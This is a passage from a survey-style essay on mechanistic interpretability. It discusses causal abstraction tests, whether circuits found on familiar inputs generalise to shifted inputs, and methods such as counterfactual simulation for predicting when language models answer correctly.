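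A further comment suggests that every explanation should state the inputs for which it holds. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but fail on inputs designed to fool them, and we would still like to explain the ordinary cases. On this view, the model in the puzzle should state that it holds only when $X_1 = X_2$. Jørgensen replies that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the model a good account of the mechanism.

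The condition is still very useful for forecasting, because it rules out applying the model to (1, 0). In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, it adds guidance. But a researcher who has never seen $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ may not think to state it.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same kind of failure in trained networks. The researchers trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier bracket the second layer attends to. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the simplified version often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right, so anyone relying on the simplified version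 would have underestimated the network.

Another of Friedman and colleagues' simplifications erred in the opposite direction. It made the second layer attend only to the bracket it weighted most. This version matched the original on new arrangements of brackets, but on brackets nested more deeply than in training it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. So a simplification may match the original under one change in the inputs but not under another. These were simplified copies of a network, not high-level causal models, but people use both to reason about a network that is too complicated to understand directly.

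### Finding the inputs on which a model holds

Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a high-level model that passes 70% of its tests. The model might be mostly right, completely misleading, or exactly right about some inputs and wrong about the rest.

Their adding network seems to be a case of the last kind. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, no model except the trivial one was fully accurate, though the model that adds the first two numbers first did better than those that add another pair first. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that at a given layer the network had got further through the addition with some inputs than with others.

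They therefore combined several high-level models into one that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs. To assign inputs to models, they tested every pair of inputs and repeatedly took the largest set they could find on which some model reached a required IIA. Any remaining inputs went to the trivial model. They call the share of inputs assigned to the other models the *strength* of the combined hypothesis. We can always raise the accuracy by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, but then the hypothesis explains less.

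The gain was clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100%, no single model in the comparisons covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, the single models also covered all the inputs. These figures describe the network but are not predictions, because the researchers chose the sets after testing all 64 inputs.

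Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a way to sort inputs that nobody has tested. They start with a stricter test on pairs. Two inputs pass if patching each variable from the first into the second gives the output that the high-level model predicts, and patching it from the second into the first does so too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task that the network does well, and discard the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer.
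2. Use DAS or another method to find activations that may carry the high-level variable.
3. Test all pairs in a sample of inputs. Draw a graph with a point for each input and a line between any two inputs that pass. If every point in a set is joined to every other, the high-level model holds on that set without exception. Finding the largest such set takes too long, and a single stray failure would break one up, so Li and colleagues look for large sets in which at least 98% of the pairs pass.
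4. Train a classifier to predict which set a new input belongs to, either from a description of the input or from the network's activations.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a comparison between two symbols in the prompt. They deliberately began with a poor high-level model that contained only the final answer. At a position shortly before the end of the prompt, DAS found activations for which this model had an IIA of about 78%. The graph then split into two sets of inputs. "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false in one set, so the final answer was the same as $o_3$, and always true in the other. This suggests that the activations carried $o_3$ rather than the final answer.

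A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the activations carry only $o_3$, and the three comparisons are independent and each true half the time. If $o_3$ is true in the source, patching always gives the predicted output. If $o_3$ is false in the source, patching gives the predicted output only when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" has the same truth value in both inputs, which happens in 62.5% of pairs. The expected IIA is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625$, or about 81%, close to what Li and colleagues measured. A middling score for one variable can therefore come from activations that carry another variable perfectly.

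Li and colleagues next added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the high-level model and repeated the procedure, which led them to $o_1$. This recovered the whole expression. The network could have computed "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)" instead. Both expressions give the same answer for every input, so no test of the outputs could have distinguished them.

The second task was closer to ordinary language. Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled the cup?". The high-level model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed. The high-level model held mostly on inputs where the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last. When Li and colleagues used that rule to select new inputs, IIA among them was 90%, and a classifier that used the network's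 features raised it to 98%. Both methods therefore predicted where the high-level model would hold outside the original sample, though the new inputs were of the same kind.

The third result is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and other attributes. IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. The procedure then found one set of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But if both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that patching the language will change nothing, so a patch that does nothing will pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions don't represent language in general. One could avoid such sets by requiring the variable to take at least two values within each set.

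Because step 1 discards every input that the network gets wrong, the sets show where a high-level model describes successful runs, but they can't be used to predict which new inputs will cause mistakes.

We could also choose the conditions first and then look for a mapping that holds under all of them. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for causal models in general. Earlier definitions required a high-level model to agree with the detailed one under either a single distribution of background causes or every possible distribution. Felekis and colleagues instead consider all distributions within a set distance of the observed one, and choose the mapping with the smallest worst-case error across them. This makes explicit the range of conditions the high-level model is meant to cover, but someone still has to choose the distance.

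### Mappings that fit any network to any algorithm

DAS can only find variables that a network stores along directions. Some networks may store a variable in a more complicated way, which a more flexible mapping could find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow any reversible mapping, we can fit any network to any algorithm for the task it performs, so we can't learn how the network works from the test.

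Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- For every output, each layer has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can be an enormous lookup table that lists, for every intervention, a state of the network that produces the algorithm's answer. Different inputs never share an entry, because no layer loses information, and a suitable state always exists by the third assumption. The table then performs all the computation that we meant to attribute to the network.

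Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on networks that could not do the task. For IOI, they used Pythia, a family of open language models, and an algorithm whose only variable records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights. On the matching task with two pairs of objects, IIA exceeded 80% in an untrained network.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in DAS. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task. They find this suggestive but say that they can't justify the restriction formally. There is also evidence that some small networks store information non-linearly, where a linear search would miss it. The restriction also doesn't remove all false positives.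 Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear mappings can pass by joining directions that have no causal connection in normal operation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that simple theories of computation make it far too easy for a physical system to count as running a program. The three researchers accept that their own definition does not exclude the contrived mappings, but they treat abstraction as a necessary condition for running an algorithm and leave open what else is needed. They think the most useful way to approach the problem is through generalisation and prediction.

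An experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows why it is promising to fit a mapping on one range of inputs and measure IIA on another. Their flexible mappings worked on new IOI sentences if the names had appeared in training, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A lookup table for certain names should fail on others, whereas a variable that records only the order of the names should still work. Ordinary held-out pairs are therefore not enough if they contain the same names as the training pairs.

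A low score on the new names could still mean either that the mapping was a lookup table or that it found a real variable that the network doesn't use for those names. A second flexible mapping, fitted to the new names, would probably succeed in either case, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right. Fitting a linear mapping to each group of names and comparing the directions would be more informative. If the directions are similar, and each mapping also works on the other group, it is more likely that the network uses the same variable for both.

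## Predicting correct answers on shifted inputs

The experiments by Huang and colleagues come closest to testing Weinberger's claim on neural networks. They use mediators found on familiar inputs to predict whether a model will answer correctly on unfamiliar ones. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2024.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

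Earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism behind each of the five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Mediator | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs only once | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names; reworded question |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether the price passes each bound | Another currency sign; typing errors |
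| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Template in another language; different worked examples |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | The position of the chosen option | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on; a distracting fifth option |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded question |

Huang and colleagues designed each shift so that the right way to solve the task stayed the same, and selected shifts that made the model less accurate. On the reworded IOI question, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 71%.

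They then built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A method scores every answer, and its AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

In ordinary use, wrong answers are usually rarer than in these test sets. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model was right 96% of the time. Suppose a method catches 80% of the wrong answers there but also flags 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 32 wrong and 192 right ones, so six out of seven flags would be false alarms.

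### Counterfactual simulation

The more successful of their two methods is *counterfactual simulation*. Suppose the new IOI sentence has the poets Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu working at a school, and Li Qingzhao decides to give someone a computer. The right answer is Ouyang Xiu, the second name. The method goes like this:

1. Take familiar sentences that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to find the directions that carry the mediator.
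2. Run the model on the new sentence and record the mediator's value.
3. Insert this value into a run on a familiar sentence, such as one in which William and Elizabeth are at the school and Elizabeth gives away the computer. The model would normally answer "William", the first name. If the inserted value means "second", it should now answer "Elizabeth".
4. Repeat with other familiar sentences.

The score for a new input $x$ is the share of the $k$ familiar runs that give the expected answer:

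$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[L_{M \leftarrow x}(b_i) = H_{M \leftarrow v}(b_i)\big]$$

The notation is the same as for IIA, with the new input as the source and the familiar inputs $b_i$ as the bases. Here $v$ is the value we expect the mediator to have. A high score means the mediator's value determines the answer across many different base inputs. Huang and colleagues assume that a model that is consistently right uses one systematic method, so a low score suggests that the model has stopped using that method.

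For IOI, $v$ can come from either the new sentence or the model's answer to it, and the choice affects which mistakes the method can catch. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Li Qingzhao", the first name in the sentence. If we take $v$ from this answer, we expect first names in the familiar runs. We then catch the mistake if the mediator encoded "second" and later layers misused it, but miss it if the mediator itself encoded "first". If we take $v$ from the sentence, we catch the mistake in the second case and miss it in the first. We also have to know which name occurs only once in the sentence, which is the right answer. The IOI scores may therefore depend partly on information that wouldn't be available when nobody knows the answer.

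### Value probing and the rival methods

*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. A linear classifier learns to tell the mediator's values apart, such as "first" from "second", using only familiar inputs that the model got right. For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A score of 0.98 for "second" predicts a correct answer with more confidence than a score of 0.55. The score will still be high if the mediator clearly has the wrong value.

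The simplest alternative predictor is the model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words (or pieces of words) in its answer. Huang and colleagues tried four versions. They used either the first few words of the output or only the words that state the answer, each at two settings of the *temperature*, which controls how even the probabilities are.

The other rival method is a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers to predict directly whether an answer is right. It was applied separately to the activations at the end of the prompt, to background activations and to the mediator. Since the method is the same each time, any difference in the scores must come from the choice of activations.

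### Results under shift

The confidence column gives the best of the four versions for each shift:

| Shift | Confidence | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, mediator | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
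| IOI, reworded | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| RAVEL, language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, option names | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

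Counterfactual simulation ranks first in 8 of the 10 settings. Its lead is large for Chinese names and changed currency signs, but for typing errors and the reworded Harry Potter question it is small compared with the variation between samples of the data.

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. This seems to mean percentage points, because simulation averages 0.862 over the ten settings and the best single version of confidence averages 0.723. The lead is only 9.5 points over the table's confidence column, which uses the best version for each shift. But picking that version requires marked answers from the new context, and the temperature that worked best on familiar inputs often didn't work best on the new ones.

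The two probe columns show how much the choice of activations matters by itself. The probe averages 0.714 at the end of the prompt and 0.781 on the mediator. For MMLU and UnlearnHP the mediator is at the end of the prompt, so the whole gain comes from the other three tasks. Simulation averages eight points higher than the probe on the mediator.

The mediator isn't always the best place for a probe. On the reworded IOI question, a probe on background activations scored 0.749 and one on the mediator scored 0.665. Simulation and value probing both scored higher than either probe, so the mediator still carried useful information, but the boundary the mediator probe had learned between right and wrong answers no longer fitted well.

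The probe at the end of the prompt did worse than guessing on that question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme failure of this kind. Probes in some early layers separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but misclassified nearly all statements that contained a negation. Probes in the middle layers did not have this problem.

Confidence did clearly better than simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages (0.931 to 0.860) and slightly better on familiar MMLU questions (0.810 to 0.785). The high-level model for MMLU covers only the multiple-choice format, which law and algebra questions share, and not how the network works out which option is right.

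The advantage of simulation also depends on how much the shift hurts the model. On RAVEL, Huang and colleagues varied the country of the cities in the worked examples. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and the best version of confidence tied with simulation at 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.739 while simulation's stayed at 0.931. The main results use Suriname, so they show the widest gap.

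Their evidence on larger models is limited. On familiar RAVEL prompts, simulation scored 0.877 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and confidence scored 0.649. With a 70-billion-parameter model, confidence scored 0.898, but simulation needed too much compute to run.

### Strong mediators that predict poorly

On familiar inputs, activations with a higher IIA usually predicted correctness better, but this relation no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not it answers correctly.

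For example, suppose some early activations encode the city in a RAVEL prompt but not yet its country. If we patch them into another prompt, the model will answer as it normally does for that city. IIA will be high if the model usually gives the right country. But if it gives the wrong country for some city, it will probably repeat the mistake in every run on familiar inputs. Those runs then all match the original answer, so the wrong answer gets a high score.

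A mediator can also come too late to be useful. If we copied the network's whole final state at the last word from the new input into each familiar run, every run would give the new input's answer with the same probability as the original run on that input, so counterfactual simulation would only reproduce the model's confidence. The best mediator comes after the step that is likely to fail, but early enough to provide information that confidence doesn't.

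Other work also suggests that a direction can have strong effects without being widely useful. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions specific to one kind of truthfulness were much better at changing a Llama model's answers than a general truth direction was, although the general one may be good enough for monitoring. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that the directions with strong effects vary between contexts, across 50 concepts and four model families. So a mediator that controls the answer on familiar prompts may have less influence on new ones.

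### Judging computer programs

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested both methods on a different problem. A model wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each one was correct. The methods had to predict whether this verdict was right. Counterfactual simulation always used the model's own verdict as the expected answer, so it didn't require knowing whether the program was correct.

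They used two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and trained each method on programs in one language before testing it on another. These are the averages over six pairs of languages:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.063. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better. The causal methods' advantage was smaller than in the experiments on Llama.

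Changing the kind of programming task hurt prediction more than changing the language. When Campos and colleagues trained the methods on contest problems and tested them on practical tasks, both causal methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, while confidence scored 0.552. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the causal methods did only about as well as confidence.

Even the success with Qwen3-Coder came mostly from recognising problems on which the model is an unreliable judge. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods, including the causal ones, scored about 0.62. The mediator helped identify which problems needed checking but was little help in finding the particular verdicts that were wrong.

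Comparing the learned directions with random ones tests whether the mediator itself matters or whether any small set of directions would do. On Qwen3-Coder, the six directions that DAS learned scored between 0.70 and 0.75 under a change of language, while six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61. On gpt-oss, the layers with an IIA above 90% did no better than random directions, and two earlier layers with an IIA of only 54% to 64% predicted better. A high IIA shows that we can use some activations to control the verdict, but we still have to test whether they predict if the verdict is correct.

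### Sums written in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used a method that needs neither a high-level model nor marked answers. They studied 13 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The median model solved 87.4% of problems like "44 + 22 =", but only 36.4% when they were in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

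For each model, they estimated which units contributed most to its answers on the numeric problems, and called the top 1% its numeric circuit. They then estimated how much this circuit contributed to each answer on the worded problems. In English, the circuit contributed significantly more to right answers than to wrong ones in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38.

The circuit's contribution predicted failure better than success. The answer was almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, but the model could still go wrong for other reasons when the contribution was large. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary for the task but not sufficient.

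Uncertainty in the model's output predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness on English problems, and uncertainty about the next word accounted for 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. But the circuit still added information in all three languages, so de Varda and colleagues recommend treating the two measures as complementary.

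Similar comparisons can also help choose between whole models. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuits that image classifiers use for each class of object in different styles of picture. A classifier scored well if its circuit for, say, dogs stayed similar across styles and remained different from its circuits for other classes. Among 48 classifiers, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on a new style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three methods that compare activations. The score doesn't identify which of a classifier's answers will be wrong.

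### Detecting mistakes and forecasting them

Huang and colleagues' methods are closer to detecting mistakes than to forecasting them, because they all need the new input. We have to run the model on that input at least as far as the mediator to get a score for how likely the answer is to be right. The methods don't give us the right answer or tell us in advance which kinds of input the model will get wrong.

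It is still useful when marking answers takes a lot of time or money, and it supports part of Weinberger's argument. The researchers studied the link from the mediator to the answer on familiar inputs and used it to learn something about unfamiliar ones. But they measured how the mediator responded to new inputs, as in Steel's comparative process tracing, rather than predicting it.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses an internal score to search for rewordings of MMLU questions that would make a model fail. The search used 241 questions that the model had answered correctly, but not any answers to the rewordings. The model failed on 20.02% of the selected rewordings, compared with 2.49% of a low-risk group. However, the search found no new type of wording that reliably causes failure.

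*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition with a harder task. Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved a mathematical problem will still succeed after a certain kind of change to the problem. In early trials, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method used a mediator that anyone had tested by intervention, so these results don't show whether using such a mediator would help.

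In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a certain edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents only read the transcript. Others could also use one of three tools that describe or list what the model's activations represent, but they predicted no better. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. This is evidence against relying on descriptions of activations, but the study didn't test mediators that researchers have identified by patching.

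The most ambitious successful forecast relied on correlation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify every training string correctly by checking either that the brackets nest properly or that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree on a string like ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

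In some models, certain attention heads detected the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones, so the researchers could predict a model's answers without running it on the new strings. When they disabled the heads, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence was a sign that the model had learned it.

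Causal evidence is still needed. The sign worked because Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had many models with the same kind of training and could see which pattern went with which rule. Someone with a single language model can't make this comparison. A third group of models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because they would have got many of them wrong. So a mediator found on familiar inputs may have little to do with the rule the network follows on new ones.

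## Whether the same mechanism operates when the task changes

When a task changes, a network may keep using the same mechanism or get its answers another way. To find out which, we first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. It could mean that the network uses the same components, such as the same attention heads. It could mean that the components keep their roles, so that a head that copied names still copies names. Or it could mean that the network follows the same rule from input to output.

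When the task changes, a network can follow the same rule using different components, or use the same components to follow a different rule. Similarly, two clerks can add up a column of figures by the same method, and one clerk can use different methods for short and long columns. The rule matters most for prediction because we can use it to work out the output for a new input, but most studies compare components because that is easier.

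### The indirect-object circuit on altered sentences

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in all three ways. Their rule for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

They found the 26 heads by working backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that directly change the scores of the two names, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on back to the heads that detect the repeated name. They sorted the heads into seven classes by role, one of which is the backup heads responsible for self-repair. They also tested some roles separately. When they simulated a Name Mover head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five most favoured words over 95% of the time,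 compared with under 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by running it alone. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three different names, so these heads could not pass on which name occurs twice. The circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one by almost as much as the whole model did, but it failed their hardest tests of whether it was missing components.

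In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the same circuit on sentences with extra mentions of Mary, like those Wang and colleagues wrote to make the model fail. One version adds "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so step 2 removes both names. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives the average difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's score. The last column is for a larger circuit that Nainani and colleagues found afterwards.

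| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Larger circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Each extra mention of Mary reduced the full model's confidence in the correct name, but the original circuit, which was meant to explain the model, performed about as well as before. With two or three mentions, the circuit outperformed the full model.

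The way researchers isolate a circuit explains this. In ordinary sentences, "John" is the only repeated name, so the original circuit connects the second "John", and no other word, to the heads that detect repetition. When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit alone on the new sentences, those heads therefore received no input from the second "Mary". They could detect only that "John" occurs twice, which always leads to the right answer. In the whole model, one S-Inhibition head attended about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attended more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject.

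Neither description of the circuit would have predicted the model's behaviour well. Under the three-step rule, the model should have no basis for choosing when both names occur twice, but it still made Mary about eight times as likely as John. Based on the isolated circuit, extra mentions of Mary should hardly matter, but a third mention reduced the model's preference for Mary by about two thirds.

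Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit the model uses on these sentences. They found no new heads, only additional connections from the extra mentions of Mary. One extra mention added 10 connections to the original 110, and two added 20. This larger circuit reproduced just over three quarters of the model's preference for the right name.

The components stayed the same, and so did their roles, except that the S-Inhibition heads could now suppress either name. The rule failed because it has no step for choosing between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found part of that step, an early head that attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when Mary comes before John. They describe the circuit as generalising surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about the heads. But a list of the heads would not have been enough to predict how much a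 third mention of Mary would reduce the model's performance.

Even ordinary IOI sentences may not all use the same circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that GPT-2 small completed correctly. The circuits fell into two clusters, one for sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and one for those that begin with "John and Mary".

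### What a comparison of components can miss

Nainani and colleagues altered one task in one small model by hand, while Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) automated the comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, repeating a sequence, and keeping track of which object is in which box. A variant might add a third person or turn an active sentence into a passive one. For each variant, they found a circuit consisting of the 5% of connections that mattered most, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain.

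Across three models, both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. IOI was among the less stable tasks, with both circuits transferring in 3 of 21 pairs. This doesn't contradict Nainani and colleagues, because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently.

When a circuit fails on a new task, the network may be using another mechanism there, but a circuit that works on both tasks doesn't show that the network uses only one. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit for a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means doing as well as the whole model and 0 means doing no better than the model with every component disrupted. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the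 circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it had apparently just combined two mechanisms, despite its high scores on both tasks.

Shared components are even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the components are large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models. They treated each attention head and each MLP block (the other main part of a layer) as one component. Within a task, the circuits for different examples used mostly the same components. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. If two versions of a task share these components,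 that tells us little, because unrelated tasks share them too.

Single neurons were fairly specific to a task but varied between examples of it. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance far more than removing another task's. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

Different components may also follow the same rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with "D", and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found in the circuit for only one frequency group also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at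 least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the search with the same kind of words and still got different circuits. They conclude that many sets of connections would do equally well and that the search picks one of them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests found two mechanisms in these networks. The tests may still have missed differences at particular positions in the text or within a component.

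The overlap between circuits depends on the search used to find them as well as on the network, so the results of Rai and colleagues cannot be read as a count of different rules.

### Circuit stability and addition

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses the similarity between circuits as a sign of whether a model has learned a task in general. Instead of deciding which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gives every connection $e$ a score:

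$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $L$ is a measure of performance, $y$ is the right answer to $x$, and $M_{-e}$ is the model without the connection $e$. The score is the average change in performance when we remove $e$. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the connections by score on each and computes the rank correlation. A model is *circuit stable* if the average correlation between subtasks is above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that we consider.

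Sun tested this on addition in Google's gemma-2-2b, with one subtask for each combination of lengths from 1 to 8 digits, which makes 64. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and near 1 every subtask forms its own family. But a second method, which maps similar circuits close together without using a threshold, showed the same groups.

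Since $a + b = b + a$, a model that had fully learned addition should do equally well whichever number comes first. The model tested was more accurate when the longer number came first, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The circuits for longer-first and shorter-first problems were in different families.

Sun describes this as a correlation and says only that it indicates a "potential causal link". Nobody made the circuits more alike and then checked whether accuracy improved. Something else could explain both differences. For instance, if the training text contained more sums with the longer number first, that might have both improved accuracy on them and shaped the circuit. Accuracy could even affect the circuit, because the connections' scores come from changes in performance. If a model nearly always gets a problem wrong, removing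 a connection can't do much further harm, and the ranking of connections may change for that reason alone.

A change of circuit isn't always a bad sign either. Sun also gave Microsoft's phi-1.5 logical expressions with and without brackets. In expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", brackets make no difference to the answer, but the model used different circuits when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits also differed for these expressions, but the model stayed accurate. To interpret the measure, we have to know whether the correct procedure is the same in both cases.

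In a third experiment, Sun asked two larger models to write out their reasoning before judging statements about sports. This made the models more accurate and their circuits more stable. The experiment comes closer to a causal test because Sun deliberately changed the prompt. However, writing out the reasoning may have improved accuracy and stability separately.

Sun accepts that two different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is still preferable. That may be a good principle for choosing between models. Another drawback of using the measure to predict how a model will do on a new kind of problem is that computing the scores requires correct answers, which we could use to measure accuracy directly.

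### A guarantee about which components belong

If circuits change whenever someone repeats the search, one remedy is to keep only the components that keep turning up. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee. For an image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Collect examples of one class, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.
2. Delete each photograph with probability $p$, and run an ordinary circuit search on those that remain.
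3. Repeat step 2 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. Include a component if it almost always appears in the circuit, and reject it if it almost never does. "Almost always" means in more than a share $\tau$ of cases, with a margin for sampling error. Leave out everything else as undecided.

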